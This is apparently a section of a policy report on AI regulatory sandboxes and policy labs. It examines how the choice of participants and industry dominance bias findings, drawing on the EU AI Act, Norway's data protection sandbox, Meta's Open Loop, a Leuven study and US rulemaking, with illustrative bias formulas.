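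An AI regulator could copy two features of ASRS. The system takes reports from individuals, so an airline cannot filter what a pilot says. The analysts who read the reports are also independent, because NASA does not let them hold jobs with the FAA or an airline.

Immunity would be harder to copy. The FAA can suspend a pilot's certificate, so its promise not to is valuable. A nurse who reports an AI error may fear her employer more than the regulator, and a regulator's waiver would not stop a hospital from dismissing her. Anonymity could protect her better, but it may remove useful details. In the 1970s, aviation organisations had the names of airlines and the makes and models of aircraft removed from the database. Leaving product names out of AI reports in the same way would hide which note-taker confuses the medicines.

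### Legal protection in the EU

Under Article 57(12) of the EU AI Act, by contrast, authorities will not fine a sandbox participant for breaching the Act if it follows its agreed plan and their guidance in good faith. This makes it less risky to show a regulator an imperfect system. But the authority can still declare that the participant broke the law, and anyone harmed by the tests can sue for compensation. Ahern suggests requiring participants to insure against such claims.

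Some critics fear the protection goes too far. Paul and Åm (2025), in *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation*, cite the argument that a firm is in practice exempt from the rules if it tests a high-risk system on real people without strict enforcement. But the protection may still be too narrow to bring out much frontline safety knowledge, because it applies to providers in a sandbox and not to, for example, a clinic that describes last year's wrong dose at a policy lab.

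Whistleblower protection is for employees. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblowing directive to people who report infringements of the Act, and the directive forbids employers to retaliate. This could help a nurse whose hospital is concealing a violation. It is less suited to everyday knowledge, because a doctor who repeats the names of medicines has found a hazard but not necessarily a breach of the law. Speaking at a workshop in front of the provider's engineer also lacks the confidentiality of a reporting channel.

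### Advising and enforcing in Norway

Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, has run an AI sandbox since 2021. Paul and Åm studied the authority's documents and interviewed three of its officials. By December 2024 the sandbox had completed 16 projects, most of them with a public-sector element. It offered no exemption from the law, and the authority's advice was not binding. Applicants also had to agree to be open about their projects, which ended with detailed public reports. Even so, 25 projects applied for the first four places.

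Some participants revealed hazards. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology gave 15 people full access to Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a user's emails and documents. The project showed that if a student emailed to ask for special exam arrangements on health grounds, the health information would reach Copilot. The assistant could also create new sensitive information by assessing the feelings of people in a meeting. The university decided against full deployment. It was probably easier for the university to be open about Copilot because it was still considering the system and did not yet depend on it.

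Officials had to build trust with participants while keeping the power to punish them. In one project, Norway's welfare administration, NAV, wanted to use AI to help manage sick leave. The authority concluded that NAV had no sufficient legal basis for processing people's data. But an official who worked on the case told Paul and Åm that when the team met legal barriers to innovation, it would, for example, press the ministry for changes in the law. In another project, on software that analyses pupils' learning, the authority advised the developers to seek the legal basis they lacked through a pending amendment to the Education Act.

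Paul and Åm see a conflict when the body that enforces data protection starts to treat it as an obstacle, though a regulator can reasonably point out that a law needs changing. They also suggest that the need for trust may encourage officials to tone down their concerns in public.

The two roles also compete for staff. In 2023 the authority had 68 employees and received more than 4,200 new cases. One official said that work on the sandbox meant putting off enforcement. Another thought the authority was unlikely to return to a finished project to take action. Participants may find that reassuring, but they cannot rely on it, because the authority's workload could fall.

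The officials hoped what they learned in the sandbox would help them ask better questions during inspections, though they gave no examples. Better questions would give a cautious firm more reason to watch what it tells the officials. They also said Norwegians' trust in the public sector made open discussion easier, an advantage other countries may lack.

Paul and Åm did not interview the participants, so their study cannot show what firms and agencies kept to themselves. Officials said nothing "horrific" had come up in the discussions, partly because most projects were at an early stage, but they would have had the same impression if participants had hidden their worst problems.

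## How does the choice of participants bias a lab's findings, and by how much?

A lab's findings depend on who takes part as well as on how frank they are, because even participants who hide nothing can describe only what they have seen. If nobody at a lab on AI note-takers has used one with an interpreter in the room, the lab will probably not learn that the drafts get worse when an interpreter is present.

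Critics of industry influence often confuse two situations: industry choosing the participants, and participants coming mostly from industry. Either can happen without the other.

The European Commission chooses the participants in its Reality Checks, meetings where mainly companies tell officials how EU rules work in practice. Its policy names "practitioners in companies" as the primary target. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry after a complaint that the Commission had exempted the meetings from its standard transparency measures. Anjinho (2026), in *How the European Commission ensures that 'reality check' consultations meet transparency requirements*, asked how the Commission keeps business interests from dominating the discussions. The complainant alleges one-sided outcomes, for example on the Digital Omnibus, the package that included the recent changes to the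 AI Act. EDRi (2025), a European network of digital rights groups, had also criticised "reality checks" aimed at industry. The claim of one-sided outcomes remains an allegation, and the Commission also had other sources. A presentation published by the Council of the EU lists three public consultations, a call for evidence and a panel of small and medium-sized firms.

Counting the provider's seats won't always reveal bias, because a provider can also bias a lab by choosing which customers take part. For example, the provider of a note-taker could convene a lab of 20 clinics, with none of its own staff present, and pick only clinics that had renewed their contracts. The list of participants would look independent, but it would leave out the clinics that had given up on the software.

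"Industry" also covers both the provider's sales manager and a doctor at a private clinic who uses the software every day. A lab full of deployers may be dominated by business and still have plenty of frontline safety knowledge.

### Five points of selection

Selection happens when someone convenes and pays for a lab, when the convenor invites people, when they accept or decline, when each organisation decides whom to send, and when someone writes the report. Much of the evidence on these steps comes from AI research and product development, not policy labs.

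The convenor and the funder can bias a lab before the discussion starts, because they choose its question. The Alliance for a Cavity-free Future, an advocacy group, was behind the King's College lab on tooth decay in July 2017. According to Hinrichs-Krapels and colleagues, the lab asked how to get more resources for preventing and controlling decay. That question presupposed that this work deserved more money, so anyone who would have spent the money on something else had little reason to attend. The alliance's aim may be good, but a provider could frame a question in the same way by asking how to reduce the burden of checking AI drafts. *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation* describes policy labs of every type, public or private, as a "neutral forum", but a lab's question can be biased even when a skilled facilitator stays neutral during the discussion.

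The convenor then decides whom to invite, and usually starts with familiar names. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined 37 projects that involved outsiders in developing AI. The projects' researchers usually recruited participants themselves, mostly through organisations. All five researchers interviewed for the paper relied heavily on personal networks, though one warned that if you stay too close to home, "you're just talking to the same people with the same interests".

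Companies seem to overlook people who neither use nor buy their products. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems. 28 percent said their system affected the general public, but only 4 percent had involved the public in its development. For affected people who do not use the system, such as patients whose appointments an AI note-taker records, the figures were 32 percent and 11 percent. Developers, senior executives and lawyers most often decided whom to involve. Most respondents came from a website that pays people to take part in research, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the industry. But a company that convenes a policy lab may well overlook the same people when it chooses participants.

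A convenor can avoid choosing participants by letting anyone join. In pilot regulation, firms volunteer to follow a trial version of a rule. The European Commission describes it as having no selection procedure and being open to all market participants or to a specific group of them. This prevents favouritism, but it leaves out people who are not market participants, such as patients, and the firms that volunteer may differ from those that do not.

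Many people who could attend will decline. At the British policing workshop, 30 of about 45 invited people attended. A clinic with four doctors that sends one of them for a day loses a quarter of its appointments on that day, while a large provider can send someone whose job is to attend meetings. One researcher interviewed by Kim and colleagues had a close colleague who emailed dozens of local non-profit organisations without securing a single collaboration. Some organisations are busy, but others may distrust whoever is asking. People who have had a bad experience with a police force or a company have a good reason to stay away, and they may know the most about the harm it can do.

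An organisation that agrees to take part also chooses whom to send, and may send nobody who uses the system. Another interviewee told Kim and colleagues that directors of advocacy or programmes were promising people to approach at a non-profit, because their position suggested that the organisation had time to collaborate. Such a director can pass on members' complaints but may never have seen the system fail. A list of affiliations does not show whether a participant uses the system, since "St Mary's Hospital" could mean a nurse or a lawyer.

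Finally, someone chooses which remarks go into the report. A lab produces many ideas in a short time, and Hinrichs-Krapels and colleagues advise convenors to pick out the messages that "will best take forward the proposed policy/practice change". This advice makes sense for a campaign, but it gives the writer a reason to leave out remarks that cast doubt on the change. Commercial convenors may go further. One practitioner told Kallina and colleagues about pressure to "try and get the answers that we want" from the people the company consulted.

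### Hazards that nobody mentions

A formula shows how much these choices can matter. Suppose a share *p* of the people a lab might invite have seen a particular hazard and would mention it. If the lab has *n* independent participants, the chance that none of them mentions it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the lab hears about the hazard with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The values of *p* in this table are invented to illustrate the formula.

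| Who takes part | *n* | *p* | Chance that the lab hears of the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| People of whom one in ten would mention it | 20 | 0.10 | 88% |
| People of whom one in fifty would mention it | 20 | 0.02 | 33% |
| The same people, but half of those who would have mentioned it stay silent | 20 | 0.01 | 18% |
| A larger lab with the same silence | 100 | 0.01 | 63% |
| Two people from a group that often meets the hazard | 2 | 0.40 | 64% |

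Twenty people are enough to find a common hazard but will usually miss a rare one. They are more likely to miss hazards if some of them keep quiet for fear of a regulator or an employer. Inviting 100 people instead helps a good deal, but two well-chosen people do as well as the 100.

To see why, suppose the hazard arises only when an interpreter is in the room. Interpreters make up 2.5 percent of everyone concerned, 40 percent of them have seen the hazard and would mention it, and nobody else has noticed it. For the whole population, *p* is then 0.025 × 0.40, or 0.01. A random group of 100 people contains two or three interpreters on average, and the other 97 or so cannot report the hazard. A convenor who thinks to invite two interpreters has about the same chance of hearing about it without the others. If the convenor invites no interpreters, *p* is zero, and adding other participants won't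 help.

The formula also separates the effect of who chooses the participants from the effect of who participates. Suppose a lab has 15 employees of the provider, who have never seen the hazard, and five clinics picked at random, each with a 10 percent chance of mentioning it. The lab has a 41 percent chance of hearing about the hazard. If the lab instead has 20 clinics and no provider staff, but the provider has picked satisfied customers who each have only a 2 percent chance of mentioning the hazard, the lab's chance falls to 33 percent. In this example, the provider lowers the chance of finding the hazard more by choosing all the clinics than by filling three-quarters of the seats with its own staff.

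Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, used the same formula to predict how many problems a test of a computer program's interface would find. They fitted it to 11 studies, some of which observed users at work while others asked evaluators to inspect the interface, and the fit was mostly very good. The average chance that one person would reveal a given problem ranged from 0.12 to 0.58 across the studies. The chance may well be lower in a policy lab, because participants have to remember a failure and decide to mention it, while a software tester can watch it happen.

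User tests can also miss rare problems. In one of the tests, of a set of office programs, 15 users revealed 145 problems, but 76 of these came up with only one user each. Nielsen and Landauer took this as a sign that more users would have revealed more problems.

Their model assumes that each person's result is independent of the others', which is often untrue of a lab. Suppose four clinics each send five people, and colleagues have all had the same experience. The lab then has 20 participants but only four independent sources, and its chance of hearing about a hazard with a *p* of 0.10 drops from 88 to 34 percent. Members of a trade association who have agreed on a position beforehand have a similar effect. Discussion can have the opposite effect, since one doctor's story may remind another of something similar, and the lab would then hear about more hazards than the formula predicts.

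Another mistake is to use one average *p* for every hazard. If half the hazards have a *p* of 0.10 and the other half 0.02, 20 people will find about 61 percent of them, but the formula gives 71 percent when it uses the average of 0.06. The estimate is too high because extra mentions of common hazards don't reveal the rare ones.

The person who writes the report can leave out much of what a lab learns. If each participant who knows of a hazard has an even chance of staying silent, a lab of 20 hears about a hazard with a *p* of 0.10 about 64 percent of the time, because one person may speak up when another does not. But if everyone speaks freely and the writer has an even chance of omitting the hazard, it reaches the report only 44 percent of the time, because no other participant can make up for the omission.

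### Averages that come out wrong

Labs often ask participants how serious a hazard is, as well as whether it exists. Let *Y* be the rating that a deployer would give and π its chance of taking part. The expected bias in the lab's average rating is then approximately

Cov(*Y*, π) / E(π).

E(π) is the average chance of taking part. The covariance, Cov(*Y*, π), is positive if deployers that give higher ratings are more likely to take part and negative if they are less likely. If ratings and participation are unrelated, the covariance and the bias are both zero.

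Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 organisations deploy an AI note-taker. Thirty percent are large and rate a hazard 3 out of 10, because they have staff to catch the errors. The other 70 percent are small and rate it 6. A large organisation has a 0.40 chance of taking part, and a small one has a 0.05 chance.

The true average rating is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 6, or 5.1. The average chance of taking part is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 0.155, so about 155 deployers attend, 120 large and 35 small. The covariance between rating and chance of taking part is −0.2205, and dividing it by 0.155 gives a bias of about −1.4. The lab reports an average of 3.7, which makes a fairly serious hazard look minor.

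This bias depends only on the ratio between the two chances. If both chances were a tenth as high, about 16 deployers would attend, which is closer to the size of a real lab. The expected average would still be about 3.7, but the actual average would vary more from one lab to the next. The next table keeps the same ratings and changes the ratio.

| How many times likelier a large organisation is to take part | Large organisations' share of seats | Average rating in the lab |
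|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 30% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 46% | 4.6 |
| 4 | 63% | 4.1 |
| 8 | 77% | 3.7 |
| 16 | 87% | 3.4 |

The eightfold gap could easily result from smaller gaps in invitation and acceptance rates. Suppose the convenor invites 80 percent of large organisations and 50 percent of those accept, for a participation rate of 0.40. If it invites 25 percent of small organisations and 20 percent of those accept, their rate is 0.05. Inviting 80 percent of both groups would raise the lab's average to 4.4, but it would remain well below 5.1 because small organisations would still decline more often.

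The bias also depends on how much the groups disagree. If large and small organisations both rated the hazard 5, the lab would report 5 regardless of who took part. Inviting only large companies is therefore a reason to suspect bias, but it does not prove it. A critic also needs some evidence that the people left out would have answered differently.

It is tempting to think that a bigger lab would solve the problem. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, explains why it usually does not. Meng's version of the formula replaces each person's chance of taking part with what actually happened, 1 for those who took part and 0 for everyone else, and it is then exact. He rewrites it as the product of three quantities:

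error = ρ × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × σ.

Here σ is how much people's answers vary, *f* is the share of the population that took part, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person took part. Random selection keeps ρ close to zero, but nothing keeps it there when people select themselves or a convenor selects them.

In a large population, even a tiny correlation can make a sample much less accurate. From a survey on the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, about 1 percent of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than answers from a random sample of about 400. The larger sample would also look far more precise, and Meng warns that more data can therefore make people more confident in a wrong result.

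The correlation in the note-taker example is about −0.44, which is very large by comparison. The lab's squared error is about 2.02. A regulator who called one deployer chosen at random would have an average squared error of 1.89, so one random call would estimate the average slightly better than a lab of 155. The call would be a much worse way to learn what goes wrong and why.

Covering almost the whole population would reduce the error, because the term √((1 − *f*) / *f*) shrinks towards zero as *f* approaches 1. The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) notes that a 99 percent sample has almost no error even if the selection is somewhat biased, but that large samples short of this offer little protection against biased selection. A policy lab with 25 seats covers far too little of the population to benefit.

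These calculations assume honest ratings and known numbers of large and small deployers, and neither assumption is safe with AI. Meng treats untruthful answers as a separate and much harder problem, and a firm that plays down its own hazards would add to the bias. Nobody appears to have measured *p* or π for a real policy lab. Even a rough estimate requires a record of who was invited and who declined, and Kim and colleagues found that many AI projects document their recruitment too poorly for outsiders to work out how it was done.

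### Does a lab need to be representative?

Defenders of labs can reply that a lab collects ideas, not averages, so its participants need not be a representative sample. One researcher told Kim and colleagues that even a small, biased sample of a group the project had left out would have been better than none.

The reply is right about finding hazards. If one nurse describes a wrong dose that a note-taker caused, the regulator has a reason to investigate, however unusual that nurse is. An unrepresentative group can even be the better choice, as the two interpreters show. To find hazards, the group needs to cover many kinds of experience, and their proportions matter much less. The reply therefore does not justify inviting 20 people with the same experience.

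A lab can find the hazards and still rank them in the wrong order. Suppose deployers also rate a second hazard, the risk that hackers will steal patients' records. Large organisations rate it 5 and small ones 4, so the true average is 4.3, below the 5.1 for errors in the drafts. In the lab, where large organisations hold 77 percent of the seats, hacking scores 4.8 and drafting errors 3.7. A regulator with money for one investigation would then spend it on hacking, which deployers as a whole consider less serious.

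When no participant in a lab mentions a hazard, that is also only weak evidence that the hazard does not exist. If *p* is 0.02, nobody in a lab of 20 mentions the hazard two times out of three. Even if the participants are independent and randomly chosen, silence from all 20 rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only hazards that more than about 14 percent of people would have mentioned. If the provider chose the participants, their silence does not rule out even those hazards.

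Agreeing on the text of a rule raises a further difficulty, because the rule would also affect people who were not there. Suppose the lab discusses a requirement to compare every AI draft with a full transcript. A large hospital can hire someone to do this, but a clinic with four doctors may have to stop using the software. Large organisations are 30 percent of deployers in the example but have over three-quarters of the seats, so most participants could support a rule that most deployers would reject. More information about hazards would not settle this, because the two groups may agree on the danger but disagree about who should pay to reduce it.

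Labs rarely stop at collecting ideas. Hinrichs-Krapels and colleagues describe sessions that rank ideas by priority and, where appropriate, seek consensus. They also want participants to feel that they own the results and to advocate for them. A convenor who runs a lab this way can't argue that it was only looking for ideas.

The dispute over Reality Checks is about much the same distinction. The Commission says its usual transparency rules do not apply because it is making direct and specific requests for facts, data or expertise. Anjinho asked how it distinguishes such a request from a consultation in which companies exchange views on policy. The distinction is reasonable in principle, since a company's account of how a rule delayed a safety update is useful even when only companies attend. But someone who describes a burdensome rule will usually go on to suggest how to change it, and once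 officials consider such suggestions, it matters that patients and trade unions are not there to respond.

Labs that accept the argument that they only need ideas could also give frontline staff too small a role. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on AI companies, found that the companies mostly involve users after the fact, to evaluate products and detect problems, and seldom in the basic design or governance of a system. A policy lab could easily do the same by asking nurses to list the hazards in the morning and leaving managers and providers to rank them and draft the rule in the afternoon.

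## Do labs on the same AI rules reach different conclusions when different people take part?

The best test of selection bias would be to give the same draft rule to two groups that differ only in their members. Nobody seems to have done this for AI, but two efforts have covered overlapping requirements of the EU AI Act. Meta's Open Loop programme presented parts of the draft Act to AI companies in 2022, and researchers in Leuven, Belgium, later worked with companies, civil society organisations and technical experts. Both examined the rule that people must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use.

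### Open Loop's participants and questions

*Artificial Intelligence Act* (Andrade and Zarra, 2022) describes Open Loop's main exercise, which ran for three weeks in June and July 2022 on a closed online forum. It tested parts of the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021. Meta designed and ran the exercise with Estonian ministries and the Malta Digital Innovation Authority. The 62 participants came from 53 companies and made 2,966 posts, including their answers to multiple-choice questions.

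Companies had to operate in the EU market and develop AI products that the Act might cover. Most participants joined after a personal invitation, though Open Loop also accepted some who applied through its website or social media. Forty-two of the companies had fewer than 50 employees, and only four had more than 250. Most participants had technical jobs, and about half had little or no experience complying with digital regulation.

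These criteria left out nearly all deployers. A clinic that had only bought an AI note-taker, for example, would not have qualified. The 2021 draft called deployers "users", and only one of the 49 people who stated their role under it chose "user" alone. Andrade and Zarra attribute this to their decision to recruit AI companies. Civil society groups and officials were among the programme's partners and observers but did not answer the questions.

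The companies did not all have the same interests. Five sold "AI governance solutions", which help other organisations manage AI and comply with rules. Credo AI, which sells such tools and later praised the programme on its website, told the forum that the Act should be much more specific about which risks to assess. A seller of compliance tools may profit from strict rules that would burden a small developer.

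Participants read extracts from the draft and, in Open Loop's words, commented on their "clarity, feasibility and cost-effectiveness". They also discussed invented cases, such as a hospital that uses another company's model. The exercise was only partly policy prototyping in the usual sense, because companies mostly judged whether they could follow the rules and did not try to follow them. For example, one aim was to test whether companies could write the technical documentation the Act requires, but Open Loop asked how confident they were that they could describe their systems.

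### What the companies concluded

The draft's Article 13 required a high-risk system to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Most of the 37 people who answered were at least somewhat confident that they could build such a system, but a substantial minority were not. Some didn't know how to explain a complex model clearly, or feared that a more explainable model would perform worse. Others worried about revealing trade secrets or helping people game the system. The company indigo.ai said that it tells users how to interact with its system, but that they can ignore the advice.

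That remark is a provider's view of the gap between work as imagined and work as done. Andrade and Zarra reply that the draft obliged users to follow the provider's instructions, so a user who ignored them would probably become liable. A lab with more deployers could have asked why people ignore instructions. If a nurse ignores them because they do not suit a busy ward, making the hospital liable will not fix the product.

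The 36 people who answered about human oversight generally expected that anyone overseeing a high-risk system would need at least average technical skill, but most participants thought everyday users should need little or none. Voxist, a speech technology company, said that requiring users to understand a system's design "would seriously limit the commercialization". Andrade and Zarra therefore distinguish a doctor who relies on a system's output from a risk manager who monitors its performance, and suggest giving them different information. The distinction is sensible, but a four-doctor clinic has no AI risk manager, so one of its doctors would have to do both jobs.

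Those 36 answers also came from only part of the group, since 53 people answered an earlier question about data quality. Andrade and Zarra do not explain the drop, and the people who stopped answering may have had different views.

The exercise led to nine recommendations. Seven ask for rules that are clearer or easier to follow:

- a better description of the roles of the organisations involved in an AI system
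- guidance on risk assessment
- guidance on data quality
- an end to the demand for data that are "complete" and "error free"
- guidance and templates for technical documentation
- a clearer distinction between the audiences for explanations
- sandboxes that offer legal certainty and protection from enforcement

The remaining two recommendations are to provide enough qualified people to check companies' documentation and to oversee AI systems. These could protect the public, since documentation helps only if someone reads it. But none of the nine recommendations is mainly about harm to people. The one on risk assessment comes closest, because it responds partly to a "limited focus on the impact of risks". Andrade and Zarra noticed that participants talked more about the causes of risk, such as biased data, than about effects on people, such as discrimination.

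Participants did discuss harm when asked about it. One case involved a company developing a system to predict for criminal courts whether offenders would reoffend. Open Loop asked which remaining risks would be acceptable. Some participants would accept a small bias if people could appeal, if anyone wrongly sentenced could get restitution, or if the system warned of errors so that a human could intervene. Others could not imagine any risk being acceptable unless a human took part in the decision. None of these conditions appears in the nine recommendations.

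Meta's public summary was narrower still. In *Testing the EU’s AI Act’s Effectiveness With the Open Loop Initiative*, a post on Meta's website, Andrade and Zarra reduce the nine recommendations to six. They keep the call for qualified people to oversee AI but drop the call for enough staff to check documentation. According to the full report, the documentation requirement might become a "paper tiger" without those staff. The post also states that participants warned against overly detailed rules that could create "an excess of red tape". In the full report, participants worried about the amount of work but also wanted more guidance, and Andrade and Zarra themselves tentatively concluded that the draft might be too prescriptive.

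### The Leuven study

The Leuven-based researchers Gils, Heymans and Ooms prototyped the Act's transparency requirements and then, with Cools, its human oversight requirements. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues briefly summarise the oversight study, *From Policy to Practice* (2025), but do not discuss the transparency results. The human oversight requirements therefore allow the closest comparison with Open Loop.

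Participants in the four-phase oversight study first mapped uses of AI and the technical properties of the systems. They then drafted compliance documents as prototypes to check whether the legal requirements could work in practice. The study found that vague requirements were a problem, but participants also saw an advantage in the law's flexibility, because it let people with different perspectives shape the documents.

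Drafting a document can expose gaps in understanding that a confidence rating misses. A provider may feel sure that doctors can oversee its AI note-taker, but then struggle to write down when a doctor should reject a draft note.

| Requirement | Open Loop: AI companies, 2022 | Leuven: companies, civil society and technical experts, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Overseers need at least average technical skill, and everyday users should need little; the EU needs more qualified workers | Vague requirements cause problems, but flexibility lets several groups shape the result |
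| Transparency (Article 13) | Most companies were fairly confident of complying; the Act should distinguish between audiences | Subject of the group's earlier study; Deckenbrunnen and colleagues give no results |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Mostly feasible but laborious; the level of detail is unclear | Participants drafted compliance documents for human oversight only |
| Risk management (Article 9) | Most understood the duty, but misuse by customers is hard to foresee | Not the subject of the oversight study |
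| Data quality (Article 10) | "Complete" and "error free" data are unrealistic | Not the subject of the oversight study |

The labs agree on one important point: companies need to know more precisely what the law expects of them. The Leuven group included people from outside industry, so this finding is probably not just a complaint by companies that dislike regulation. This evidence is limited, though, because Deckenbrunnen and colleagues do not specify which participants found the vagueness a problem.

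The clearest difference concerns flexibility, but it is smaller than it looks because Andrade and Zarra value flexibility too. They argue that a highly detailed law is harder to comply with because it leaves less room for interpretation. For them, the main benefit of flexibility is that it gives a company some discretion in how it complies. In Leuven, the benefit was that several groups could influence what compliance would mean. Nobody could have observed this in a forum made up almost entirely of AI companies.

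### Possible explanations

The participants are one plausible reason for this difference. A provider reads a rule as a task for its staff to carry out, whereas a civil society organisation is more likely to think about the people the rule should protect.

Participants in the British policing workshop and in Open Loop reacted differently to AI tools for predicting reoffending. The workshop groups that rejected the tools objected that the tools predict arrests rather than harm, whereas Open Loop's participants mostly discussed bias and the conditions for tolerating it. This might be because police officers and community representatives may know more than software developers about how arrests happen. But the workshop's participants were also asked whether the use was acceptable at all, while Open Loop's were given a system already in development and asked which remaining risks to accept.

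Different questions could also explain much of the gap between Open Loop and Leuven. People asked to comment on clarity, feasibility and cost will mostly talk about those things. If Open Loop had asked 62 patients the same questions, they too might have said little about harm.

The text of the law had also changed. Open Loop used the 2021 draft, while the Leuven study appeared after the EU had adopted the Act and probably used a later version. The change seems modest for these two requirements. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, a system must still be transparent enough for people to interpret its output and use it appropriately, but those people, who were called "users" in the draft, are "deployers" in the final text. Some Open Loop participants had thought "user" included a patient affected by a hospital's AI system, and the new word makes that confusion less likely.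 Developers must still design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026.

People's experience of AI had changed more than the text of the rules. ChatGPT came out about four months after Open Loop's forum closed, so participants in a later study had probably seen much more AI in daily use, whichever organisation they came from.

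Finally, the Leuven participants drafted documents together, while Open Loop's participants answered questions online. Drafting together tends to expose disagreements, which gives people more reason to appreciate a law that leaves room to resolve them.

Two cases are not enough to tell these explanations apart, because the participants, date, questions and method all differed between them, and the legal text probably did too. The formulas for selection bias do not help either, because they require an estimate of how the people left out would have answered.

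Open Loop's programme also included an EU survey on transparency when people interact with AI, apparently aimed at end users. Because the survey and the company forum had the same convenor, comparing them provides some evidence, though limited, about the effect of participants. *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Open Loop's web page about the whole programme, lists a report on transparency that seems to present the survey results. The report recommends notifications designed around users and more information about how AI makes decisions. Some companies in the forum had worried that explaining their systems would help people to game them. End users may want more openness than providers do, but the survey also asked different questions.

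### Meta as convenor

Open Loop has a reasonable defence against the charge that it was lobbying. Most of its participants came from small companies, which formal consultations often miss. In their post for Meta, Andrade and Zarra argue that start-ups in particular need to be heard while the EU writes the Act. Public bodies from two member states were partners, and the programme published five reports.

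The main report also names the companies and attributes quotations to them, so a reader can check who had an interest in a particular answer. Andrade and Zarra admit that recruiting only AI companies may have biased the answers. They cite a 2021 paper on policy prototyping that Gils, one of the Leuven researchers, co-wrote. They also warn that companies may misjudge their ability to comply, and that the findings may not apply to medium-sized and large companies.

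Some of the findings were awkward for Meta, which develops AI models that other companies build on. Participants pointed out that a company using somebody else's pre-trained model may be unable to document how the developer trained it. Andrade and Zarra accept that this raises the question of whether the supplier should provide the information. The small companies usefully raised a problem that a large supplier would have had little reason to mention in its own reply to a consultation.

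The objection is that Meta, a company the Act regulates, helped to set the questions, ran the forum and employed both of the report's writers. An invented case about a hiring tool biased against women illustrates the risk. A consultancy had built the tool with an open-source machine learning framework from a "social technology company", and participants had to decide who was liable. Meta is a social media company that developed PyTorch, a popular framework of this kind. Few participants held the framework's supplier responsible.

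They may well have been right, since the case described unrepresentative training data as the most likely cause. Some participants also thought that the supplier should warn people about known flaws. But Meta had an interest in the answer to a question it had helped to write. As thanks, participants could attend talks by Meta's PyTorch and AI research teams, and some who continued to the next phase could receive advertising credits on Meta's platforms. These rewards were modest, and nothing suggests that Meta altered anyone's answers, but a small company hoping for a good relationship with Meta had little reason to criticise it.

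Open Loop also claims that the 2024 Act incorporated many of its key recommendations, but the order of events makes its influence hard to establish. When Open Loop asked participants about data quality, it showed them a European Parliament proposal that already softened the demand for complete and error-free data. A parliamentary committee was also working on the responsibilities of providers and users before the main report came out. The final Act could therefore have matched several of the recommendations even if Meta had never run the programme.

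### OpenAI's workshops on mental health

Companies also write rules for how their AI models should behave, and this process can resemble a policy lab, although the rules are not law. In *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2026) observed 19 online workshops that OpenAI organised with outside researchers over 15 weeks, from January to April 2024. Nine specialists in clinical mental health helped draft rules for how a model should answer people who ask about their mental health. OpenAI and its data partners recruited and paid the specialists, and OpenAI or one of its collaborators set each session's agenda.

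The specialists began by sorting examples of what users might ask. Later they proposed rules, merged similar ones and voted on them. Feng and colleagues noticed that the specialists wanted to see quickly how a rule would change the model's answers, so they built PolicyPad, a tool that lets a group edit rules together while each member tests them on the model.

Feng and colleagues then tested the tool with 22 specialists in mental health and law, who worked in eight groups. PolicyPad led to more novel rules than a baseline, compared with existing documents such as OpenAI's rules for its models. The new rules included more specific guidance on when a model should refer someone to a human expert, and on asking for essential information early in a conversation.

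This result suggests that a change of method can alter the rules a group produces even when the participants are the same kind of people, which is a reason for caution in comparing Open Loop with Leuven. The workshops also suggest that a group chosen by a company can concentrate on safety if its task is to decide how to help a vulnerable person. Feng and colleagues do not report which of the specialists' rules OpenAI adopted. They defined an expert as someone with at least two years of work with clients and an advanced degree, completed or in progress, which excluded people who knew the subject only as patients or chatbot users.

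## What happened to rules when industry held most of the seats?

Companies can dominate a policy lab without affecting the law, because officials may ignore the lab's report or allow for its bias. Whether dominance matters can only be judged from cases where a rule followed. In those cases, a critic has to show not only that industry held most of the seats, but also that the text changed in the direction industry wanted, that industry caused the change, and that the public was worse off as a result.

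### Contacts with the US environmental agency

In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wagner, Barnes and Peters studied 90 standards for toxic air pollution that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued. They used the agency's files to count its informal contacts, such as meetings, telephone calls and letters, before it published each draft. Industry had an average of 84 contacts per rule, and public interest groups had 0.7.

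The imbalance continued after publication. Public interest groups commented on only about half of the rules, and most of the significant changes the EPA then made weakened the standard.

The agency had good reason to talk to industry. Under the Clean Air Act, a standard for existing plants could be no weaker than the average achieved by the best-performing 12 percent of them, and the plants' owners had much of the information needed to calculate that average. A call from a factory engineer might have supplied a measurement, a request for leniency, or both. The files do not show which, and they include only the contacts that somebody recorded.

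The study shows that access was extremely unequal when the text was easiest to change, which is also when most policy labs work. It can't show what the drafts would have contained if public interest groups had called as often as industry did.

### Negotiated rulemaking

US law requires negotiated rulemaking committees to represent all the affected interests. Their results can therefore test whether negotiation among all these interests produces rules that people accept, but not what happens when industry dominates.

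Supporters of negotiated rulemaking had promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits. Coglianese (1997) checked both promises in *Assessing Consensus*. The EPA's negotiated rules took about 2.8 years on average, compared with about 3 years for its rules in general. Opponents challenged 6 of the agency's 12 finished negotiated rules in court, compared with about a third of its significant rules overall. Coglianese argued that negotiation creates its own disputes, such as over who gets a seat and what the committee agreed.

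Philip Harter, a lawyer who helped develop the procedure, objected that Coglianese had counted delays that arose after the committees finished, and that many of the lawsuits were minor. The sample is also small. If opponents had challenged four of the 12 rules instead of six, the rate would have been ordinary. Supporters had promised that negotiation would reduce lawsuits, and it did not clearly do so, but the record is less damning than a 50% challenge rate suggests.

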